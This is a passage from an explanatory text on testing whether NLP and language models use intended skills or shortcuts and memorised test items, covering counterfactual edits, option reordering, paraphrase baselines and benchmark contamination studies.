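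Surprisingly, at most 8.4% of the trained judges' answers moved to step 30. The other new errors landed elsewhere after the faulty step. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have made it look as though these judges hardly used it. A tester who moves a cue should therefore also measure the loss of accuracy and compare it with the loss for a system that cannot see the cue.

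## Changing the input to see whether the answer follows

Xu and Gao moved a cue without moving the error. A tester can also edit the part of an item that determines the correct answer and check whether the system's answer changes accordingly. Both methods test the system being evaluated on complete items, unlike a partial-input test.

Some edits to a test item change its correct answer, and others leave it the same. A system with the intended skill should switch to the new answer after an answer-changing edit and keep its old answer after an answer-preserving one.

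### One item, two edits

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) includes an NLI pair that suits both edits. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A system could label this pair correctly by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise.

Swapping the two people gives the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words as before but no longer entails the hypothesis. An edit that preserves the answer could change the premise to "The judge received payment from the actor", which still entails the hypothesis although it no longer contains the word "paid".

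The table shows how three invented systems without the skill would answer.

| | Original premise | People swapped | Premise reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed |
| **Word-overlap rule** | Entailed | Entailed | Not entailed |
| **Always "entailed"** | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| **Remembers the original item, answers "not entailed" to anything else** | Entailed | Not entailed | Not entailed |

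All three systems answer the original correctly. A system that keeps its answer after the swap has either ignored or misread who paid whom. A system that changes its answer after the rewording either depends on something that should not matter, such as the word "paid", or is so unstable that almost any edit affects its answer.

One edit is not enough. The constant answer passes the rewording, and the system that remembers the original passes the swap.

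### Scoring both versions together

Suppose a test contains items with two possible answers, plus an edited version of each item that changes the correct answer. A model that relies only on a shortcut unaffected by the edits gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50%, but its score is zero if the tester gives credit only when both answers are right.

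Pair scores can also separate systems with the same accuracy. Suppose one system compares the sentences properly in 60 of 100 pairs and uses such a shortcut on the other 40, getting one item right in each. It gets 120 + 40 of the 200 items right, or 80%. Another system compares the sentences properly in 80 pairs but gets both items wrong in the other 20, perhaps because it confuses "lend" with "borrow". Its accuracy is also 80%, but it gets 80% of the pairs right, compared with 60% for the first system.

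If the accuracy *a* is at least one half, the pair score can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 to *a*. If errors on the two versions are unrelated, it will be about *a*², or 64% in this case. Some drop from accuracy to pair score is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate a shortcut. Random guessing between two answers also scores lower, getting only 25% of the pairs right compared with 50% of the individual items.

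### The classic designs

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, the test set that Joshi and colleagues later used, to detect three versions of the word-overlap rule. In every pair, all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. In the first version, they are scattered through the premise, as in the example of the judge. In the second, they are an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced"). In the third, they are a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept"). HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each, and the rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs.

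McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT, the best of them, scored 84.1% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, all four answered "entailment" almost every time, so their accuracy was nearly perfect when that was correct and mostly below 10% when it was not. BERT got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Average accuracy over all of HANS would have been close to 50%, which looks like guessing and hides how consistent the errors were.

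Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was entailment, so they were not following the rule that HANS tests for.

The training data probably explains much of the models' failure. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. After they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on HANS. Some of that gain came from learning the templates. When they left passive sentences that entail the hypothesis out of the added pairs but kept those that do not, BERT got 0% on the omitted type. A high HANS score is weak evidence of the intended skill if the developer trained on similar pairs. A low score can also mislead, because Joshi and colleagues found that BERT did far better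 on pairs from MultiNLI itself where word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, edited the data to cancel out a cue. The task gives a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the system must choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim. For example, with the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", the right choice is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

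BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But the word "not" was a cue to the right answer. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. On the test items alone, it was correct only 52% of the time, so this word cannot account for much of the score. BERT evidently had other cues, since it scored 71% when given only the two statements, without the claim or the reason.

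Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every item, in which they negated the claim (here, to "Google is a harmful monopoly") so that the other statement became the right choice. Every word in the statements now appears equally often in right and wrong choices, and any system that ignores the claim gets exactly half the items right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% and reached 53% at best.

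The result shows that BERT's original 77% was not evidence of comprehension. Niven and Kao go a little too far in concluding that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", because a model that followed the argument but overlooked the negation in the claim would also score 50%.

Mirroring worked because of how that dataset was built, but Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for datasets in general in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. People who know the dataset well edit test items by hand, usually so that the answer changes. For example, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" becomes "before she was picked", which reverses the order of events. The edits are small, so most of the cues in the original item remain and now point to the wrong answer. An item and its edits form a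 contrast set, and a model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, it took one person about a week to produce around 1,000 items. They advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the edits would then test that model's quirks. They say the method's main limit is that a model's successes prove little, since nobody can write every possible edit, though its failures are informative.

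Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted methods from software testing. Their tool, CheckList, is a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple new items aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test makes answer-preserving edits, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
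- A directional expectation test makes edits with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests often need no answer key, because the tester only compares two outputs of the same system.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tested sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling at the time. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's systems failed 100% of the tests and Google's failed 90%. Changing a place name in the tweets changed the Google system's result for 21% of them.

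Some of the failure rates are less informative than they seem. BERT failed on 95% of plain neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 82%. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but the models had never learned to give such an answer because their training data had only positive and negative labels.

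Their results for duplicate questions show again why one kind of edit is not enough. RoBERTa scored 91.3% on the usual test of whether two questions mean the same thing. It always labeled questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased" as different, so somebody who ran only this negation test would have concluded that RoBERTa understood negation. But 89% of the time, it also labeled questions about becoming "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as different, although they mean the same thing. A rule that calls two questions different whenever only one contains "not" would produce much the same results.

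In a user study, NLP practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### Swapping in another premise or picture

Writing edits by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* gives an automatic alternative. For NLI, the tester takes the pairs that a model labels as entailment or contradiction and replaces each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. The new premise is nearly always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the model should change its prediction to "neutral". The attentiveness score is the share of predictions that change, averaged over five random swaps.

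Elazar and colleagues, who designed the test, checked 50 swaps by hand for each of ten datasets and found that the label should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. As they added more worked examples to the prompt of GPT-3, an early large language model, the model's accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* therefore shows that a model can gain accuracy while making less use of part of the input.

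This test is easy to pass. A random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis, so the word-overlap rule would stop predicting "entailment" and get a high score. Passing shows that the premise affects the answer, but not that the model compares the two sentences correctly.

The test is better controlled when the tester knows the correct answer for the replacement input. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems whether particular findings were present in chest X-rays. They then kept the question but substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The table covers the six systems that receive images and only the questions they had originally answered correctly.

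| System | Kept its answer, same correct answer | Changed its answer, opposite correct answer | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82% | 60% | 42 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% | 31 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% | 1 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The last column gives the informedness of the answers to the substituted X-rays, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It is roughly the sum of the other two columns minus 100.

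LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to everything. Mistral changed 15% of its answers when the researchers swapped in X-rays with a different correct answer, and 14% when the new X-rays had the same correct answer, so the changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Without the second comparison, the 15% would have looked like slight use of the image.

The other four systems kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. This percentage reflects how badly a system reads X-rays as well as whether it ignores them. RAD-DINO, for example, is a set of image classifiers that never see the question text, and it kept 40% too, so it must have misread many of the new X-rays or leaned towards one answer for that finding. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists tested by Lotfinia and colleagues scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between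 50% and 73%.

### Changing the order of the options

On multiple-choice tests, the simplest edit that preserves the answer is to reorder the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, put the options for 1,140 MMLU questions in every rotation, so that each option appeared once in each position. They counted an answer as flipped if the model did not choose the same option every time.

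| Model | Accuracy | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

A model that flips on a question must be wrong in at least one rotation. Claude Haiku can therefore have answered at most 77.5% of the questions correctly in every rotation, compared with at most 79.7% for GPT-4.1 mini, even though Claude Haiku is the more accurate model.

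Asking Llama to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but it still flipped on 53% of the questions. Its accuracy also became much more even across the four positions, so a check for a favourite letter would have detected little bias. Hanna and Feng recommend reporting accuracy, the flip rate and the imbalance between positions, since each can improve without the others.

A model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and a guess can easily depend on the order of the options, so a flip doesn't always mean that the model relied on position when it could have used knowledge. Guessing probably explains part of Llama's high rate. The edit can also make a question confusing, because 78 questions in the sample have an option such as "all of the above", which makes little sense at the top of the list. These four models are small or fairly old, so the rates may not hold for the strongest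 current ones.

### How current models do

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail as completely as BERT did on HANS. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models handle everyday interactions between robots and people. One part gives the model explicit social norms and then reverses them, so a model that relied on its prior idea of good manners would pass only the original version. Models passed 57 cases with the original norms, and they passed 56 of those again with the norms reversed. This is strong evidence that they passed by following the instructions, but it doesn't cover the cases they failed with the original norms.

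Current models do less well when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

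The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the whole family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a lenient version of the score that allows some failed attempts, which suggests they had the abilities but did not use them reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models.

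A drop of this size can occur even if the model isn't using a shortcut. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The consistency score is still more useful to somebody who wants to automate a task and can't check every result.

Kelly and colleagues also chose easy questions that models sometimes get wrong, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore show how models do near known weak spots, and would presumably be higher on easy questions chosen at random.

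### When an edit changes more than the answer

A lower score after an edit may only mean that the edited items are harder. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) made seven variants of each of 1,600 questions about how a short scene continues, in English and Chinese, and tested 41 models on them. Most of those models are now well out of date. Qwen-Max, for instance, got 91% of the original questions right and 74% of the variants. People got 96% of the originals and 97% of the variants, so the variants were no harder for them.

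Rewording the questions made little difference to the models' scores. Some of the other variants are new tasks, such as putting shuffled sentences in order or choosing the most likely scene for a given ending. These also need new wrong options, and a model may score lower on them even if it took no shortcut on the original. Human scores show that the variants were no harder for people, which is some evidence that the tasks themselves are not harder, but difficulty for people is not a reliable guide to difficulty for models.

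Models did worst when the edit added a negation, averaging 9%. Guessing would average 25%, so they were systematically choosing wrong endings. In one example, a woman walks up to a barbell and grips it, and the text continues "The lady will not". The correct ending is "swings and lands in her arms", because it is the least plausible thing for her to do.

The models may well have failed to account for the "not". But writers seldom deny something no reader would expect, so lifting the weight is the more natural ending after "will not". When Li and colleagues tested open models without asking them to reason, they took the ending each model rated most probable as its answer. A model could therefore fail such an item because it predicts what people write well.

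A tester can reduce these problems by having people answer the edited items without seeing the originals, and by keeping the edits as small and natural as possible. However, some answers change after any edit at all, and neither precaution addresses this.

### Comparing an edit with a plain paraphrase

Researchers often use edits to look for bias. If changing a patient's gender changes a model's diagnosis when gender is irrelevant, the model appears to be biased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this edit to 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

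Their method is to build a baseline of harmless edits that are about as large as the edit under study:

1. Work out what share of the words, or parts of words, the edit under study changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original item and change about the same share, without altering the meaning.
3. Run the system on the original, the edited item and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the edit under study moves the answers further from the original than the paraphrase does.

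Matching matters because longer edits are likely to change more answers, so an unmatched paraphrase could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Yang and colleagues applied this method to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant against the baseline. The method can still find real effects, such as the clear gender bias it detected when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

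The share of changed answers is a crude measure for this purpose. Suppose swapping the gender changes 15 of 100 answers, all from "doctor" to "nurse", and paraphrasing changes 15 answers in no consistent direction. The shares are equal, but only the gender swap has a consistent effect. The share also misses any shift that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities for each item was far more sensitive, and that a regression could also show the direction of the effect.

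An edit that fails to beat the baseline may still have an effect, since the test may have too few items to detect a small one. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of some questions. Even so, a model that changes one medical answer in seven after a harmless rewording has a problem, whatever the cause, because its accuracy on the exam depends partly on how the examiners phrased the questions.

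The same comparison is useful for tests of skill. Lotfinia and colleagues made it with X-rays that had the same correct answer. Without those X-rays, random changes in Mistral's answers would have looked like responses to the picture. When an edit should not change the answer, running the unedited item several times shows how much of the change comes from randomness in the model's output.

### Could these items reveal a shortcut at all?

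Before running any model, a tester can check whether the planned items would distinguish the intended skill from the suspected shortcuts. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, call this an identifiability audit. The tester lists rules a system might follow, including the intended skill, and works out how each would answer every item. If a shortcut gives the same answer as the skill on every item, no score on those items can tell them apart, and adding more items of the same kind will not help.

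For example, in the table about the judge and the actor, all three shortcuts match the correct answer when only the original premise is used. Adding the swap rules out all but the system that remembers the original, while adding the rewording instead rules out all but the constant answer. With both edits, none of the shortcuts matches every correct answer.

Luo and colleagues did this for short logic problems, where a program works out whether a statement is true, false or unknown. They wrote seven rules, including one that always updates its answer correctly, one that keeps its original answer and one that changes its answer after any edit. All seven gave identical answers on the unedited problems. Separating the three rules described here required both edits that change the correct answer and edits that preserve it.

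The other rules involve the format of the answer. One works only for some assignments of the letters A, B and C to "true", "false" and "unknown". Others work only when the model writes out its answer, or only when the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the three letters. Each problem has three versions, six assignments of letters and two ways of getting the answer, so testing every combination takes 36 observations. However, two observations are enough to tell the skill from the six other rules: an answer-changing edit for which the model writes out its answer, and an answer-preserving edit for which the researchers compare probabilities.

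They also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the main comparison, the models got 62% of the original problems right, but they got the original and both edited versions right only 32% of the time. Luo and colleagues present this gap as evidence that accuracy is different from responding correctly to edits. The gap alone is weak evidence, because three unrelated answers that are each right 62% of the time would all be right only 24% of the time.

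Their pilot experiment is more revealing. When the models had answered the original correctly, they kept their answer after 92% of the answer-preserving edits but switched correctly after only 17% of the answer-changing ones. The models may have a strong tendency to stick to their original answer, or they may be reluctant to answer "unknown", which was the correct answer after every answer-changing edit in the pilot.

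An audit covers only the rules on its list. In this study, the answer-changing edits replaced a fact that the conclusion depended on, while the answer-preserving edits added an irrelevant fact, so the two kinds of edit differed in length and wording. A system could use those differences to decide when to change its answer. It might give the same answers as a system with the intended skill on every item without following any of the seven listed rules.

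## Separating skill from earlier exposure to the test

Contamination can let a model answer test items from memory, without having the skill being tested. Memory helps only with items the model has seen or close copies of them, whereas a cue such as the word "not" also helps with new items made in the same way. Most tests for contamination rely on this difference.

### How seen items raise a score

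Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as low as models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them. With up to 316 copies, no model solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems.

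These models were far too small to solve the problems any other way. A stronger model that had seen the test would also solve many of the changed problems, so its score would drop less and the drop would be harder to detect.

Multiple-choice tests seem to need fewer copies in the training data before scores rise, probably because the model only has to choose among a few options rather than reproduce a whole solution. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into training data. A model with 774 million parameters got 49% of unseen questions right, 65% of those it had seen four times and 81% of those it had seen 12 times.

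### Exposure that fades

That model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Many recent models train on over ten times as much text, and Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text can erase the gain from earlier exposure. For a model with 124 million parameters, including the test questions 12 times in its training text added 18 points of accuracy at twice the usual amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the usual amount.

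They also trained a partly trained open model, OLMo-7B, on four copies each of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of that gain disappeared.

Finding a few copies of a test in the training data therefore doesn't prove a score is much too high. But the gain was largest when copies were spread evenly through training, which is presumably how a popular benchmark appears in web data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the forgetting experiment and found that 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect at the end of training.

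A model also has less time to forget test items that appear in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies each of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary examples produced the highest average, 61.2%.

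### Searching for the items

Developers can search their own training data for test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, describes a search for documents that share runs of eight words with benchmark items. The highest contamination rate was 0.026% of documents, in the data for teaching the models to reason, and the developers removed the matches.

That rate is a poor measure of how much of a test has leaked. Though small, it would amount to 260 in a million documents, enough to cover a fair part of a benchmark with 1,000 items. The share of test items that appear in the data is more useful, and a tester who knows which items they are can recalculate the score without them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for a method of selecting training text that had raised benchmark scores by 2.05 points. The 163 items that shared a run of 13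 words with the training data did not explain the improvement, which was 2.10 points without them.

Searching training data for wording that matches test items misses paraphrases and translations, as the developers of K2-Horizon acknowledge. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for training examples with the same meaning as a test item and found that standard filters removed few of them.

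Outside researchers rarely have a model's training data, so they search the web for test questions instead, as Balepur and colleagues did in *BenchMarker*. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them because the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. However, a question can be online without being in a given model's training data.

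They estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science and maths subjects. They calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4 (0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054). This does not measure the effect of contamination, because the result would be the same if models did no better on the flagged questions than on the others.

Another method is to hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar hid a word in each question and, separately, one of the wrong options. Six models filled in enough for them to flag, on average, 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Their baseline is random guessing, which has a success rate close to zero for a missing word. But a person who has never seen a question can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence, so much of the 72.5% may reflect ordinary language skill.

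### Writing a fresh test

A tester can avoid the search by writing new items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written to resemble those in GSM8K. A model whose GSM8K score reflects skill should do about as well on the new problems if they are equally hard.

To match the difficulty, the researchers showed writers three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with the same number of steps. They later discarded some problems so that the answers would be of similar size. They then checked the match in three ways:

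- People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers. For a model that scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points between two sets of this size. A consistent gap across a family is therefore better evidence than a small gap in one model.

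Contamination probably explains only part of the gaps. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose, and one of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers reported that the training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release. Either practice could raise the score even if the training data contained no test items.

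Later work has found similar gaps in newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models score 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of memorised GSM8K text in four small open models, but none when the same problems used redefined arithmetic operations. The paper treats this as confirmation that GSM8K leaked into the models' training data.

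Other researchers are more cautious about the original result. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that GSM1k might be harder than GSM8K in some way nobody matched, or that models might be familiar with GSM8K's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the study can't rule out that some models had seen GSM1k. This concern matters more now because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the problems by June 2025.

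It is hard to match the difficulty of the new set to that of the original because nobody can measure how hard a problem is for a model independently of what the model has already seen. The number of steps is a rough guide, a speed test with 14 people can't detect small differences, and the two older models were too weak at maths to reveal much. The researchers also discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer, which removes mistakes but may also remove hard problems. The resulting set may be too easy, which can hide contamination, whereas a set that is too hard can suggest contamination that isn't there.

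### Changing the details of old items

Rewriting the old items keeps more of their difficulty. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 5.1 points. It fell by 7.0 points when GPT-4o also described key terms indirectly, but in that version the model also has to work out what each description refers to. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them.

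Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, changed the facts instead of the wording. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacements preserve the logic, so figures that added up to a total still do. Nine models scored between 1.3 and 5.3 points lower on the invented versions.

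On reasoning questions whose answer had changed, only 1% to 3% of the models' mistakes were the real-world answer. If the models had been recalling answers, that share should have been much higher. The questions were also newly written, so the models can't have memorised them. A drop in score after a tester changes the names in a question may therefore only mean that models reason better about familiar subjects.

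### Shortcuts or memory on MultiNLI

Earlier studies found that models trained on MultiNLI kept much of their accuracy after researchers deleted every noun from the test items, even though people found many of those items difficult or impossible to label. Large language models might do this because they remember the items, or because cues such as "not" remain. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested both explanations on eight large language models and several smaller models trained for the task.

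They measured the share of above-chance performance that each model kept. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance was 33.3%, so it kept 72% of its above-chance performance. Where possible, they also corrected for a model's tendency to favour one label. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by plain accuracy, but 49% after the correction.

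ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, so they left fewer cues than MultiNLI's writers did. Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so memory was a reasonable first guess. The researchers checked it with three indicators of contamination:

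- **Missing words.** Qwen3.8-27B filled in 43–70% of hidden words in tasks with two sentences, mostly by copying them from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and it was about as high for ANLI as for MultiNLI.
- **Unlikely words.** A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has seen, even to the least likely words in it. OLMo 3 32B did so most clearly on two of the three parts of ANLI. Both use Wikipedia passages, so it had probably seen the passages rather than the test.
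- **Exact matches.** The researchers searched public OLMo training data for runs of 13 words. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in those two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses, which people wrote for the benchmarks, rarely appeared for either.

The models did worse on the benchmark with more matches, so seeing the premises did not help them cope without nouns. The researchers also compared items with and without a matching premise in 80 combinations of model, dataset and edit. Only seven differences were statistically significant, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

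Cues in the hypothesis explained more of the results. For the three language models that coped best on MultiNLI, removing nouns reduced accuracy less on items that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone than on other items. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", reduced accuracy more on those items than on the others. The remaining models did not show this pattern consistently on MultiNLI.

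For a more direct test, the researchers made 368 new items, using premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote hypotheses for 316 of them. Of these hypotheses, 168 imitate MultiNLI and 148 avoid its best-known cues. The other 52 items pair sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those that received the intended label.

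The table shows the share of above-chance performance each model kept without nouns.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New items, MultiNLI style | New items, fewer cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
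| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MultiNLI's style, which they could not have memorised. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested showed the reverse, keeping 42–59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models cope without nouns because of shortcuts in the dataset. With nothing removed, the models correctly answered 93–98% of the items with fewer cues, so they could also draw the inference without those cues.

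This is good evidence that cues are enough to produce the pattern, but memory may still raise scores on MultiNLI itself. The researchers say they can't rule this out for models whose training data are secret. They acknowledge that their search covered the training data of an earlier OLMo version, checked only two runs of words per sentence or passage, and would have missed paraphrases. Most of the new items had only one volunteer's label, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses with fewer cues were longer. Since all the models answered the same items, a quirk of those items could have affected all eight results.

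### Comparing items from before and after training

If a benchmark adds items every year, a tester can compare a model's performance on items from before and after its training data ends. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with BioASQ, a series of biomedical question sets, after removing the evidence passages that accompany the questions. On questions asking for a specific fact, every model kept a similar share of its performance without the passages on old and new questions, within the margin of error. This suggests that the models were using biomedical knowledge rather than memory of the older questions.

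The comparison depends on knowing when the training data end, and Qwen3.8's developers have not published that date. The questions may also become easier or harder over the years, and a new question can be about an old fact that many web pages already explain.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix a reported fault in the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers removed many faulty problems from the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

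To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each test problem, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when given little more than its ID. These responses show that the models had seen some of the problems or their solutions, but they don't show how much that raised the models' scores.

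The second reason is that some tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a particular function name that the problem never mentions, and others check for features it does not ask for. Because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems among the benchmark's 500. A model that solved none of them would score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

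These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem does not give, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the problem did not state and associated it with a later version of the software.

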